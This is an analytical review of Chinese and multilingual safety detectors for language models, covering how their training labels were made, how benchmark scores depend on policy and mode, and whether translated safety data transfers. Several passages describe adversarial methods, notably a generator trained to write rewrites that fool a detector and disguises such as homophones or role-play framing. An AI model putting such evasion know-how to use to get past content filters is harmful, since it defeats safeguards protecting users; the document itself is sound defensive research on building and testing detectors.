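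Yu and colleagues used a more varied set of models to label CHILLGuard by vote. Models from four Chinese developers labelled each sample safe or unsafe, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from a fifth developer, broke ties. DeepSeek-V3.2 also assigned each unsafe sample to one of the 31 risks, without a vote.

Three trained people then checked 1,000 samples. They agreed closely (kappa = 0.888), and the models' label matched their consensus 86.4% of the time. If that rate holds across the dataset, about 55,000 of the training labels and 7,000 of the test labels differ from what people would have chosen.

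The 86.4% figure is the accuracy of the vote, not of any single model. Five independent models that were each 86% accurate would reach 97.8% under CHILLGuard's voting rule, and they would need to be only about 72% accurate each to reach 86.4%. Alternatively, the models may be more accurate than that but share mistakes. There is some sign of this, since Yu and colleagues report that the remaining errors were concentrated in obscure borderline cases. Publishing each model's accuracy would show how much voting improved the result.

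In building SingGuard's training set, disputed examples are discarded rather than settled by majority vote. One model writes an example meant to be either risky or harmless, and a second model labels it. If the label doesn't match the intended one, the example is removed. A larger model later checks the remaining examples and removes any whose label it disagrees with.

If all three models were independent and 86% accurate, this procedure would keep 64% of the examples, and 99.6% of those would have the right label. It produces cleaner data than a vote but discards more examples, including many of the hard cases that are most useful for training a detector. The second and third models both come from the Qwen family, so the real gain in accuracy is probably smaller.

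The team labeled its test set by a vote among seven models and reports discarding examples for which neither label received at least four votes. Seven votes split between two labels always give one label at least four, so this rule can only remove examples on which at least one model gave no usable answer.

### How two halves of a dataset correct each other

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" labels come from disagreements between a strict model and a loose model. Both were trained on one half of the data and used to label the other. Qwen Team split the data because a model is unreliable at labelling examples it trained on, and may simply repeat their existing labels.

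The strict and loose models were trained on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. The technical report contradicts itself about the effect of adding safe examples. It first says that doubling their share made a model more permissive, but then says that the strict model, which tended to answer "unsafe", was the one with extra safe examples.

The first statement is almost certainly the correct one. A classifier learns how common each label is as well as what each kind of text looks like, and it combines the two:

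$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{safe})} \times \frac{\text{unsafe training examples}}{\text{safe training examples}}$$

If a borderline text is 1.25 times as likely to occur among unsafe examples as among safe ones, a model trained on equal numbers of each will put the probability that it is unsafe at 56% and flag it. If the training set has twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones, the probability falls to 38% and the model doesn't flag the text. It rises to 71% if that ratio is reversed.

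The description probably swaps the two models. This does not affect the "controversial" labels, which apply whenever the models disagree, regardless of which is stricter. But a developer who followed the description and added safe examples to make a detector stricter would make it more lenient instead.

The equation also shows that the builders control how many texts are labeled controversial by choosing the proportions of safe and unsafe training examples. If one model is trained on twice as many safe examples and the other on twice as many unsafe ones, ideal models would disagree about every text whose first ratio is between one half and two. With three times as many instead, the range would be one third to three, and more texts would be labeled controversial. Qwen Team chose the proportions by testing the models on a validation set.

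After adding these labels, the team split the data in half again to correct ordinary mistakes. They trained Qwen3-32B on one half and used it to correct the other. This raised the final detector's average F1 by about 0.5 to 1 point, depending on the test and mode. In strict mode, the entire average gain on prompts came from ToxicChat, since the small changes on the other six tests cancelled out.

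Exchanging halves works best for isolated mistakes. If annotators or models mislabelled one joke but labelled a hundred similar jokes correctly, the correct labels in the other half will usually outweigh the error. But if the original Qwen voters labelled every joke of that kind unsafe, both halves contain the same mistake, and exchanging them won't correct it.

### Learning from what fools the detector

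Relabelling cannot supply examples that the dataset lacks. To find those, Yu and colleagues had a generator and a detector train each other:

1. The team trains a first detector on the 405,007 samples.
2. The generator, a small model with few safety restrictions, rewrites each sample four times. The team trains a new detector on the originals and the rewrites.
3. This detector labels the rewrites, and the generator grades their quality from 1 to 5.
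4. The generator trains on pairs of rewrites, learning to prefer those that the detector got wrong.
5. The improved generator writes a new set, and the team trains the final detector from scratch on this set and the original samples.

The pairs in the fourth step also account for quality. A good rewrite that fooled the detector ranks above any rewrite that did not. A poor rewrite that fooled it ranks above a good one that did not, but the team never pairs two poor rewrites because the generator would learn little from the comparison.

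Preference optimisation makes the chosen text in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. A setting called $\beta$ controls how strongly the generator is held to its original behaviour. In the standard method, *direct preference optimisation*, $\beta$ stays fixed. In CHILLGuard's version, it changes with the generator's progress:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta \times \frac{\sigma(\text{average margin in this batch})}{\sigma(\text{running average margin})}$$

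The margin measures how far training has moved the generator towards the chosen text, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. If the batch has a margin of 1 and the running average is 0.5, $\beta$ rises from 0.1 to about 0.12, which limits how much the generator changes on pairs it has already learned. On difficult pairs, $\beta$ falls and the generator can change more. The formula gives one value for each batch of 16, although the team describes this as an adjustment for each example.

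Compared with a fixed $\beta$, the new method raised the final detector's F1 by about one point for the two larger models and ten points for the smallest. So for the larger models, most of the benefit came from adding rewrites rather than from the new method.

The weak point is that a rewrite counts as successful if the detector's output differs from the original prompt's label. If rewriting has made a harmful prompt harmless, a detector that labels it safe is correct. The generator would then be rewarded for removing the harm, and the final detector would learn to label a harmless question unsafe.

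One published example seems to show this happening. The original prompt asks for a text that portrays a religious group as terrorists. The improved generator rewrites it as a request to analyse how the media stereotype a religious group and so encourage prejudice. This is a normal question for a media studies class, though Yu and colleagues present it as a better disguise. A detector that learned to flag it would repeat COLD's mistake with comments that oppose prejudice. The team does not describe checking the labels of these rewrites, though it could have put them through the same vote as the original data.

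Lenin and colleagues checked more carefully whether apparent mistakes were real. They compared each case that HaloGuard's detector got wrong with their written policy. Of 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version, they judged 66.6% to be genuine. In 19.4% the test's label was wrong, and in 18.1% the test followed a different policy (some cases had two causes). The split is close to what Ren and colleagues found when they audited a Chinese detector.

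The team used only the genuine errors as seeds for new data. Models expanded them into 106,043 paired responses, and a separate judge model checked both labels in each pair. The team then trained a copy of the detector on these responses, but the copy did worse than the original on public tests in an early trial. Averaging the two models' weights worked better than either model alone.

Many of the original errors came from the same six public tests the team later used to report its results. The team kept copies and near-copies of the test items out of the training data, which prevents the detector from memorising answers. The tests are still not independent, because the team designed the new data to fix weaknesses those tests had exposed.

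## How accurate are detectors in Chinese and in English?

Qwen3Guard does almost as well in Chinese as in English when the material is the same. Qwen Team tested it on English datasets and on Chinese translations of some of them. Five tests exist in both languages, and the team ran the 8B model on each in strict and loose mode. In eight of these ten comparisons, the F1 scores for the two languages differed by 1.2 points or less. The choice of mode often affected F1 more than the language did.

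The table shows F1 scores. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for strict mode, which treats "controversial" items as unsafe, and the second is for loose mode.

| Test (number of items) | Detector | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| **Prompts** | | | |
| ToxicChat | Qwen3Guard-8B | 68.9 / 82.8 | 68.0 / 78.7 |
| WildGuardTest | Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.9 / 85.6 | 88.0 / 84.8 |
| Qwen Team's political test (1,412) | Qwen3Guard-8B | – | 88.6 / 72.3 |
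| CHILLGuard's test (51,745) | Qwen3Guard-8B | – | 77.4 / 52.4 |
| CHILLGuard's test (51,745) | CHILLGuard-8B | – | 89.8 |
| **Responses** | | | |
| BeaverTails (3,021) | Qwen3Guard-8B | 86.6 / 85.5 | 87.1 / 85.1 |
| WildGuardTest (1,689) | Qwen3Guard-8B | 78.9 / 77.3 | 77.7 / 77.3 |
| XSTest (446) | Qwen3Guard-8B | 92.1 / 93.7 | 88.2 / 93.3 |
| Qwen Team's political test (4,038) | Qwen3Guard-8B | – | 90.4 / 85.3 |
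| PolyGuardPrompts (1,709 per language) | Qwen3Guard-8B | 78.4 / 78.9 | 76.6 / 77.1 |
| PolyGuardPrompts (1,709 per language) | HaloGuard 2.0-Poly | 87.1 | 83.5 |

WildGuardTest contains both adversarial and ordinary requests, and XSTest contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous. PolyGuardPrompts has the same conversations in 17 languages.

Other detectors' scores drop more in Chinese. From English to Chinese, the score of NVIDIA's NemoGuard-8B fell from 75.6 to 51.0 on ToxicChat and from 81.6 to 60.7 on WildGuardTest prompts. PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, trained on 17 languages, lost less than two points on each of those tests, but its score on WildGuardTest responses fell from 77.9 to 70.2.

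Qwen3Guard's scores on the translated tests may be inflated. Qwen Team translated the tests with its own software, which it had also used to produce training data in other languages, so the detector may have adapted to that style. Translated English prompts also contain few of the puns and allusions that Chinese users rely on. On RTP-LX, a multilingual test of insults and slurs, loose mode scored 74.8 in English but 62.4 in Chinese, although strict mode scored above 90 in both.

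### How much of a score is policy

On English prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B scores higher on Aegis in strict mode (91.4, against 76.0 in loose mode) but higher on OpenAI's moderation dataset in loose mode (81.3, against 68.8 in strict mode).

Strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags and more, so it can't miss more unsafe items than loose mode does. If strict mode has a lower F1, extra false alarms must be the cause, which means the people who labelled the test considered many of the controversial items safe.

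Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 for the 8B model on seven English prompt tests, but this average uses the better of the strict and loose modes on each test. The published scores average 86.2 in strict mode alone and 86.3 in loose mode alone. PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, which has only one mode, averages 87.0.

The higher figure is reasonable for an operator who labels a sample of its own traffic and picks the mode that fits, but too optimistic for one who must choose a mode without knowing how strict the labels will be. Qwen Team also trained a version of the 4B model without the "controversial" label. It averaged 85.8 on the same seven tests, while the version with the label averaged 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode. The extra label therefore lets operators adjust the detector, but does not make it more accurate on average if they never change the setting.

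Policy matters less for responses than for prompts. The largest gap between the two modes on any English response test is 6.3 points, compared with 15.4 for prompts. Qwen Team suggests that dataset makers disagree about borderline prompts. Some allow them because the chatbot may still answer safely, while others want to block them. Judging a response involves less guesswork because the chatbot's answer is already available.

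Detectors in Chinese differ most on Qwen Team's own political test. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 88.6 on its prompts in strict mode, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B scored 48.3, and the other six outside detectors scored below 20. Those six were probably following policies that do not count such content as unsafe. The test is also easy to score well on. Because 862 of the 1,412 prompts are unsafe, a program that flagged every prompt would score 75.8, which is higher than Qwen3Guard scored in loose mode. On the two translated prompt tests, Qwen3Guard-8B averages 78.0 in strict mode and 81.8 in loose mode, and PolyGuard-Qwen-7B averages 78.5.

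Human verdicts depend on policy too. Zhang and colleagues, who developed ShieldLM, had ChatGLM3-6B answer 420 adversarial Chinese prompts and judged the replies under loose and strict rules. People considered 90.2% of the replies safe under the loose rules and 74.3% under the strict ones. ShieldLM's estimates were fairly close, at 88.8% and 78.1%. GPT-4 was too lenient under both sets of rules, rating 97.6% and 86.4% of the replies safe.

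### CHILLGuard on its own test

On the test set that Yu and colleagues built, CHILLGuard-8B has an F1 of 89.77 and Qwen3Guard-8B has 77.44 in strict mode. The reported improvement of 15.92% is relative, and the absolute gap is 12.3 points. Switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode lowers its F1 by 25.1 points, about twice that gap.

A developer's own test is a good way to check whether training worked. Yu and colleagues wanted a detector for 31 risks based on Chinese rules, and they could not have checked whether they had one with translated English tests. They can also use their test to compare versions of the detector. Trained only on the original 405,007 samples, CHILLGuard-8B scored 78.87, barely ahead of Qwen3Guard. Nearly all of the final version's lead came from later rounds of training on generated rewrites.

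The same test is a poor way to rank CHILLGuard against detectors that follow other rules. One of the test's five areas covers inaccurate and unhelpful content, for which Qwen3Guard has no category. In that area, the smallest Qwen3Guard model scored 45.25 in strict mode, while the smallest CHILLGuard model scored 80.15, mostly because of what each team designed its detector to flag.

The labels are a deeper problem, because the same models voted on both the training and the test data, and people agreed with the vote only 86.4% of the time. If this rate holds for the test set, where the vote labelled 48.4% of the prompts unsafe, a detector that always agreed with people would have an F1 between 84 and 88, depending on whether the disagreements were mostly false alarms or misses. CHILLGuard-8B scores higher, so it seems to agree with the voting models more often than people do. It has probably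 learned some of the models' mistakes, which the test labels count as correct. Scoring every detector on a few thousand test prompts with human labels would show how much this affects the scores.

### CHILLGuard on other teams' tests

Yu and colleagues also tested detectors on five outside sets of prompts, translating those that were not already in Chinese. Without their own test, CHILLGuard-8B averaged 74.5 and Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode averaged 59.8. CHILLGuard-8B scored 77.4 on ChineseSafe and 73.4 on SafetyPrompts, while Qwen3Guard-8B scored 59.8 and 58.5.

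This is better evidence than the results on CHILLGuard's own test, though CHILLGuard was trained on PolyGuard's Chinese data and one of the five sets is PolyGuard's test. The team also trained Qwen3Guard-8B further on CHILLGuard's data, which raised its score on ChineseSafe from 59.8 to 69.1 and on SafetyPrompts from 58.5 to 64.6. The data evidently helps on tests other than the one built alongside it.

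LlamaGuard3-8B scored higher than CHILLGuard-8B on three Chinese response sets, averaging 83.3 to CHILLGuard-8B's 79.2. This is not surprising, because the new part of CHILLGuard's training data consists entirely of prompts.

Yu and colleagues' scores for the larger Qwen3Guard models look doubtful. In strict mode, the 8B model averaged 59.1 on those response sets, while the 0.6B model averaged 80.4. On Chinese responses from PolyGuard, their score for the 0.6B model is close to Qwen Team's (73.3 and 74.0), but for the 8B model they report 55.0 and Qwen Team reports 76.6. A fault in how Yu and colleagues ran the 8B model or read its output seems more likely than a difference in translation, which would probably have affected both models.

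If so, their prompt scores for Qwen3Guard-8B may be too low as well. They report 73.1 on Chinese WildGuardTest prompts, while Qwen Team reports 88.0. CHILLGuard-8B scored 80.3, which is between those two figures, so it could be better or worse than Qwen3Guard-8B. The two teams translated the test separately, so a third team would have to run both detectors on one translation to find out which scores higher.

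ShieldLM also scored higher on its own test than on outside datasets. On its own test of 550 English and 585 Chinese exchanges, its F1 for unsafe responses was 89.8 across both languages, against 76.5 for GPT-4. It scored 83.7 and 83.9 on two outside datasets and 66.4 on a third, DiaSafety, whose responses are unsafe only in context. Zhang and colleagues had removed controversial cases from their own test to make the comparison fair to detectors without custom rules, which also made the test easier.

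### A newer comparison

In the HaloGuard 2.0 report, Lenin and colleagues compare their English detector with 17 others on six response tests, with 12,347 responses in all. Their detector has the highest average score, 83.63, but the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3Guard both average 83.57. The team chose their detector's alarm thresholds on these same tests. When they instead chose the thresholds on one half of each test and measured on the other half, the detector's average was 83.3, so the three detectors are effectively tied.

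HaloGuard and Qwen3Guard-8B have different strengths, however. HaloGuard scored 81.7 on SafeRLHF, compared with 70.5 for Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode. On WildGuardTest, HaloGuard scored 71.9 against 78.9 because it missed 30.1% of the unsafe responses. For a developer, the test that most resembles their own traffic is a better guide than the average. HaloGuard is also much smaller, at 0.8 billion parameters.

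On English prompts, the 4B version of HaloGuard 1.0, a companion detector, averages 92.1 across the seven tests that Qwen Team used, according to the same report. That score, obtained with one setting throughout, is about five points higher than PolyGuard-Qwen-7B's.

HaloGuard 2.0-Poly, the multilingual version, has a larger lead over Qwen3Guard on PolyGuardPrompts, but the comparison is uneven. Lenin and colleagues used their detector's failures on that benchmark as seeds for new training data, and the detector's average score over the 17 languages then rose from 64.9 to 83.1. The new examples may differ from the test items, but Qwen3Guard was not adapted to the benchmark in this way.

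Developers often copy their competitors' scores from earlier reports, as Lenin and colleagues did. This saves computing time, but the copied scores still reflect the original choices of translation and mode, and copying can introduce mistakes. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lists Chinese XSTest scores among its results for prompts, but its figures for the other detectors match those Qwen Team published for responses, so the average for "prompts" appears to mix the two tasks.

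### Where detectors go wrong

Indirect wording weakens some detectors much more than others. Zhang and colleagues tested several detectors on a set of adversarial exchanges and a set of implicitly toxic responses. Llama Guard 2's F1 for unsafe responses was 64.1 on the first set but 30.2 on the second. GPT-4's F1 fell from 80.7 to 73.2, and ShieldLM's stayed at about 84.

The effect of Chinese homophones and allusions is harder to isolate. About 62% of the prompts in CHILLGuard's test are rewordings, but Yu and colleagues report scores by type of harm, not by rewording technique. CHILLGuard-8B's score fell from 89.8 to 85.3 when they left rewording out of training, so training on reworded prompts helps, but this does not show which technique causes the most errors. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) isolates one kind of disguise by changing the visible form of a text's characters while keeping its content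 fixed.

In both languages, detectors flag some harmless text because it contains alarming words. On XSTest, switching Qwen3Guard-8B from loose to strict mode added false alarms that lowered its F1 by 1.6 points in English and 5.1 in Chinese. The English test has only about 78 unsafe responses, so a single extra false alarm can lower the score by about half a point. WildGuard-7B had the best English score, 94.7, but scored 83.2 in Chinese.

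Lenin and colleagues give examples of harmless English expressions that their detector flags, such as "coke" for the drink and "kill the lights". Translating "coke" into Chinese requires choosing between the word for the drink and the word for the drug, so a translated test loses the ambiguity. Chinese has its own ambiguous words, and a test for them has to start from text originally written in Chinese.

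The user's prompt also causes false alarms. In an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0, 37.4% of false alarms came within the first three tokens of the response, before the chatbot had written anything harmful. A detector like this could stop the reply to the drunk driver after "Please don't", before it gets to the advice to call a taxi.

Averaged over Chinese, Japanese and Korean, HaloGuard 2.0-Poly missed 7.5% of the unsafe responses in PolyGuardPrompts, compared with 4.6% in English. The gap was smaller for safe responses, of which it wrongly flagged 6.0%, compared with 4.7% in English.

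The evidence on reasoning traces, the text that some models write before their final answer, is in English. Qwen Team had reasoning models respond to BeaverTails prompts, and people labelled the results. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 84.0 in strict mode, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B 81.1 and LlamaGuard4-12B 59.3. A trace may discuss a dangerous request at length before the model declines it, so a detector that reacts to the topic will raise many false alarms. Lenin and colleagues left traces out of HaloGuard's training and testing for this reason.

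Long dialogues have had even less attention. CHILLGuard's test uses single prompts and ShieldLM's uses single exchanges, while Lenin and colleagues list scoring whole conversations as future work. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a detector would notice a danger that builds over ten turns.

### Tests by other groups

*TWGuard* (2026) covers part of the comparison between languages by testing several detectors on harmful Mandarin prompts from one region. It runs Qwen3Guard in both modes, which is fairer than picking the better mode for each test, although the study also proposes its own detector. Many of the detectors it tests do not list Mandarin as a supported language, so their low scores may reflect use outside their intended range.

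*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) used human verdicts to compare chatbots' safeguards across languages. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with differences between types of harm. The study also checked a judge model and found that people were still needed for subtle cases. It did not test detectors, but its design would suit such a test. A group with no stake in any detector could collect native Chinese and English examples of the same harms, have people label them under both a strict and a loose policy, and run every detector with the same code.

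## Can safety data be translated instead of collected in each language?

Translating an English dataset is much cheaper than finding and labelling unsafe text in Chinese. In 2022 Deng and colleagues tested whether translated data works as well as native data. They used Baidu's software to translate 59,336 English comments that people had labelled for a public competition on detecting toxicity. They then trained one detector on these translations, one on COLD's original Chinese comments, and one on both.

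| Training data | Accuracy on translated comments | Accuracy on COLD's test comments |
|---|---:|---:|
| Translated comments | 91% | 60% |
| Both | 69% | 81% |
| COLD | – | 81% |

The detector trained on translations did well on other translated comments, but it scored 60% on native comments, no better than a program that calls every comment inoffensive. Excluding comments that oppose prejudice, it wrongly flagged 44% of the inoffensive comments, compared with 11% for the detector trained on COLD.

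Adding the translations to COLD's own training data did not improve accuracy either. The detector trained on both raised slightly fewer false alarms but caught 78% of the offensive comments instead of 85%.

### Why did the translated data fail?

Deng and colleagues blame cultural differences and machine translation errors. The two datasets also differ in topics and probably in labelling rules, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

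The 91% does not show that the translations were good, because the same software translated the training and test comments, so both share its mistakes. But translation has improved since 2022. Qwen3Guard scores almost the same on most English tests as on their Chinese translations, so current software probably does little damage to plainly worded requests.

COLD and the English data differ greatly in topic. In COLD, 39% of the test comments are about prejudice against people from particular regions, but the English data labels only bias concerning race, religion, disability and sexuality. A detector trained on the translations would have had little chance to learn what people say about Henan or the north-east. Of the toxic English comments, 52% concern none of the labelled kinds of bias.

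The best evidence that the labels conflict is that adding COLD to the training data lowered accuracy on the translated comments from 91% to the 69% in the table. The share of toxic comments caught also fell, from 94% to 51%. Poor translation can't explain the drop, because the translated comments had not changed. COLD counts a comment as offensive only if it attacks a person or group, so the detector may have learned from COLD to accept rude comments that the English annotators had called toxic.

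A cleaner experiment would translate COLD's training comments into English and back into Chinese, keep their labels, and train a detector on the result. Any loss of accuracy on native comments would come from translation alone. Asking COLD's annotators to relabel a sample of the English comments would show how much the labeling rules differ.

### Translating questions and adding local ones

In *A Chinese Dataset for Evaluating the Safeguards in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2024) combined translation with new local material. They started from Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that a responsible chatbot should not simply answer. Three native Chinese speakers translated and rephrased the questions by hand, and a fourth reviewed them. They also replaced most foreign names with local ones; "Christina" might become "Zhang San", for example.

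This gave them 899 questions in the five risk areas of the English set, such as malicious uses and discrimination. They then wrote 100 questions about sensitive subjects in China, 20 each on politics, controversial history, regional and racial issues, society and culture, and law and human rights.

The team also wrote two kinds of variants for each of the 999 questions. The first makes the risky question look safer, to test whether a model still detects the risk. The second is a harmless question that keeps some of the sensitive words. For example, a question about whether people from Shandong commit more crime becomes one about whether people living in Shandong feel safe. The full set has 3,042 questions, including 999 harmless ones that a model should answer.

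Five models answered all of them, and GPT-4 judged the replies. The table shows how many it considered harmful.

| Model | General risks (2,726 questions) | Region-specific risks (316 questions) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen-14B | 21 | 25 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 25 | 37 |
| ChatGLM3 | 22 | 50 |
| Xverse-13B | 28 | 50 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 15 | 113 |

The region-specific questions make up a tenth of the set but account for 71% of the harmful replies. LLaMA-2, a model trained mainly on English, gave the fewest harmful replies about general risks and by far the most about region-specific ones. Its failures were spread fairly evenly across the five local subjects, while ChatGLM3 did worst on controversial history.

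A translated test without the local questions would therefore have ranked LLaMA-2 first instead of last. Wang and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-2 ranked last because nobody had trained it to follow local policies and laws. They also suggest that models trained mostly on Chinese understand the questions better, but this is unlikely to explain the result because LLaMA-2 did well on the general questions, which were also in Chinese.

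The judge also applied a different standard to the region-specific replies. For general risks, it checked, for example, whether a reply contained false information or could help someone cause injury. For region-specific risks, it had to take China's official position and check, for example, whether the statement would be suitable for a Chinese official to make. An accurate account of a historical event could fail that test. Many of LLaMA-2's 113 failures may therefore be conflicts with Chinese policy that would not count as harmful elsewhere.

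The small numbers for general risks are not precise enough to rank the models. When two of the researchers labelled 366 replies from GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 agreed with them on 88% of them but did no better than chance on the harmful ones. If GPT-4 also missed about half of the harmful replies in the main test, the true totals could be roughly twice as high.

XSafety, another multilingual test, covers ten widely used languages. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) cite it among studies that found popular models gave more unsafe replies to users writing in languages other than English. The S-Eval results show that this does not hold for every model in Chinese. Wang and colleagues say XSafety's prompts are fairly short and less likely to challenge current models.

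### Translating training data on a large scale

PolyGuard, one of the detectors that Qwen Team and others used for comparison, relies heavily on translation. Its training set has 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, including Chinese. According to Bansal and Mishra, the examples come from human-verified machine translations of WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset, and from real conversations in several languages. Its test set, PolyGuardPrompts, comes from the same kinds of material.

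*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a detector for prompts in 46 languages. Its developers first generated harmful prompts in English, each paired with a harmless prompt on the same topic. They also made adversarial versions that hid the harmful request, for example in a story or a role. They translated the basic pairs but not the adversarial versions, because those depended on English phrasing and had less reliable labels.

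Harmless prompts need to be translated as well as harmful ones. In an earlier attempt, the team translated only the harmful prompts, so almost all of the detector's training examples in non-Latin scripts were dangerous. The detector then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. A developer who adds translated attacks to an English dataset can easily make the same mistake, and a test made up only of harmful prompts would not reveal it.

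The translating model had to describe the tone of each prompt and then keep it, so that a curt message did not become a polite one. A program removed translations that had turned into refusals, and a second model checked that translated harmful prompts still made the same request. In a trial with Amharic, however, the second model rejected 29 of 30 translations of harmful prompts, although they were accurate. The team therefore switched this check off for Amharic and other African languages that the model could not judge reliably.

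The table gives results for the larger of the two models, with 4 billion parameters.

| Languages | Safe prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 16.1% | 0.3% | 90.3 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 17.6% | 1.9% | 88.6 |
| European and Hebrew | 12.7% | 1.3% | 91.6 |
| Arabic script | 17.8% | 2.6% | 88.2 |
| Indic | 60.7% | 9.3% | 67.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 52.6% | 12.0% | 68.4 |

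The detector does almost as well in Chinese, Japanese and Korean as in English. The gap looks much wider in the team's discussion because they compare the other languages with a far lower English false-alarm rate than the one in this table.

In the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, the detector flags more than half of the safe prompts. The team attributes this to a shortage of harmful examples, which make up 28.7% and 30.1% of the two groups' training data. But the share is lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, at 25.4%, and the detector works well in those languages. A smaller share of harmful examples should also make a detector more lenient. Poor translations or the base model's weaker performance in Indic and Southeast Asian languages seem more likely causes.

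The team describes the figures in this table as an internal evaluation and says their average agrees with the detector's score on PolyGuardPrompts. But the figures may well come from PolyGuardPrompts itself, because the published averages match those obtained by weighting its 17 languages equally, with Hindi as the only Indic language and Thai as the only Southeast Asian one. In that case, the agreement would confirm nothing, and the poor results would cover only two languages.

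HaloGuard 1.0 has an average F1 of 88.0 on PolyGuardPrompts, compared with 87.1 for the best PolyGuard model. HaloGuard's developers consider this strong evidence of transfer because they used different English source material. But they also report modelling some of their examples on 49,550 prompts from WildGuard's training data, and PolyGuardPrompts is partly translated from the same collection. The detector was therefore probably trained on prompts similar in style to the test items, even if the items were new to it.

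### Does a detector need training data in every language?

CREST supports 100 languages after training on only 13. It is based on XLM-R, a model that had already learned from text in all 100 languages and represents each sentence as a list of numbers. Bansal and Mishra chose the training languages in three steps:

1. They translated one set of prompts into all 100 languages and averaged XLM-R's numbers for each language.
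2. A program sorted the languages into eight groups with similar averages.
3. They picked one or two languages with plenty of available text from each group. Chinese and English are both among the 13.

They then translated Aegis 2.0, an English safety dataset with about 30,000 training examples, into the 12 other languages and trained the detector on all 13 versions.

The larger CREST model, with about half a billion parameters, averages an F1 of 86.3 on six English tests. On translations of these tests into 11 languages that were not in its safety training, it averages 84.8. The lowest score is 82.6, in Icelandic.

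Two smaller experiments compared this kind of transfer with training in the target language. In Assamese, a detector trained on Assamese translations scored 84.7, while one trained on Hindi scored 83.9. In Sindhi, the detector trained on Hindi scored 86.1, while the one trained on Sindhi scored 85.6. Translating the training data into these two languages therefore brought almost no benefit.

Bansal and Mishra also trained detectors on Chinese alone, Hindi alone, or both, and tested each detector on six languages from each of two groups.

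| Training language | F1 in Indic languages | F1 in East and Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chinese | 82.7 | 85.8 |
| Hindi | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Both | 87.6 | 87.4 |

Each training language works better within its own group, but Hindi is less than a point behind Chinese in East and Southeast Asia, while Chinese is 3.6 points behind Hindi in the Indic group. Bansal and Mishra think that a detector trained on Chinese learns features of individual characters that do not transfer. The scores alone do not show this, and translation quality could also contribute to the difference. The gain from using both languages may come partly from having more training examples.

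These results are encouraging for a team that cannot collect data in every language. But the training examples and tests outside English are all machine translations, so the results show that a detector can recognise much the same requests in another language, but not whether it would recognise what speakers of that language actually write.

### Chinese is more than one setting

Even a dataset written in Chinese may not suit every Chinese-speaking region. *TWGuard* gives the example of 媳婦 (xífù), which commonly means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking regions. A prompt about same-sex marriage may also need a different label in Singapore than in Taiwan.

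Researchers at Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese telecoms company, built a dataset of 18,134 prompts from two public collections, one of real conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and the other of posts from PTT, a large Taiwanese discussion board. The texts include local slang and political terms, sentences that mix Mandarin with Taiwanese Hokkien, and Zhuyin, a set of phonetic symbols. Translated English prompts are unlikely to contain any of these.

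Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service first flagged suspicious texts. At least two people then labelled each one and found 669 unsafe prompts, of which 621 came from PTT and only 48 from conversations with the chatbot. To get more unsafe prompts like those that users send to a chatbot, the team used a model with its safety restrictions removed to rewrite harmless chatbot prompts as harmful ones. People checked the results and kept 633.

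The team fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on about nine-tenths of this data and reserved the rest for testing. F1 rose by 0.289 on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with the strongest alternative for practical use, TWGuard cut the false-alarm rate by 0.037, which the team reports as a 94.9% reduction. These figures imply that the rate fell from about 3.9% of safe prompts to 0.2%.

This is a large gain from a small dataset, but local language is only part of the explanation. TWGuard also learned the team's blocking rule, which lets many sensitive prompts through for the chatbot to handle, while the general detectors follow other policies. A better comparison would be a detector trained on the same number of translated prompts, labelled under the same rule.

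The first labelling step also has a weakness, because no person checked most of the 16,832 safe prompts. They were labelled safe because the two tools gave them low scores. If the tools missed an insult in Taiwanese slang, it may be labelled safe in both the training and the test data.

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, tried a cheaper way to get local material. They had a language model write prompts in eight languages used in Southeast Asia, specifying a country, a cultural topic and an imagined speaker for each prompt. The country matters because customs differ even between neighbours. Thailand and Myanmar both celebrate Songkran, for example, but the Buddhist bathing ceremony comes at the end of the festival in Thailand and at the beginning in Myanmar.

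This method produced 870,000 examples per language. Native speakers checked 3,200 examples in total and rated about 80% as good, 12% as correctly labeled but less well written, and 8% as poor. On a test of Southeast Asian cultural safety by some of the same researchers, the largest SEA-Guard model scored 79.5 for prompts and 75.2 for responses. ShieldGemma, a general detector from Google, scored 75.1 and 55.2. These scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, a measure that does not depend on a single alarm threshold.

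The experiment did not include Chinese, but the method could probably produce separate data for Taiwan, Singapore and mainland China. The method's main risk is that the model can only write about customs and expressions covered by its training data, so it would be a poor source of new slang.

### Which harms carry over in translation?

Requests for help with a crime or a dangerous act seem to translate well. Whether they are harmful depends more on what the user wants to do than on the wording, and HaloGuard 1.0 misses few of them in translated Chinese, Japanese and Korean prompts. This evidence is incomplete because a translated test can contain only the harms in the English original.

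Translation works much less well for insults against groups, judging by COLD, although differences in labelling make the size of the loss uncertain. It hardly works at all for political and historical questions, because the English set contained none about subjects that are sensitive in China, and any label would depend on whose rules apply.

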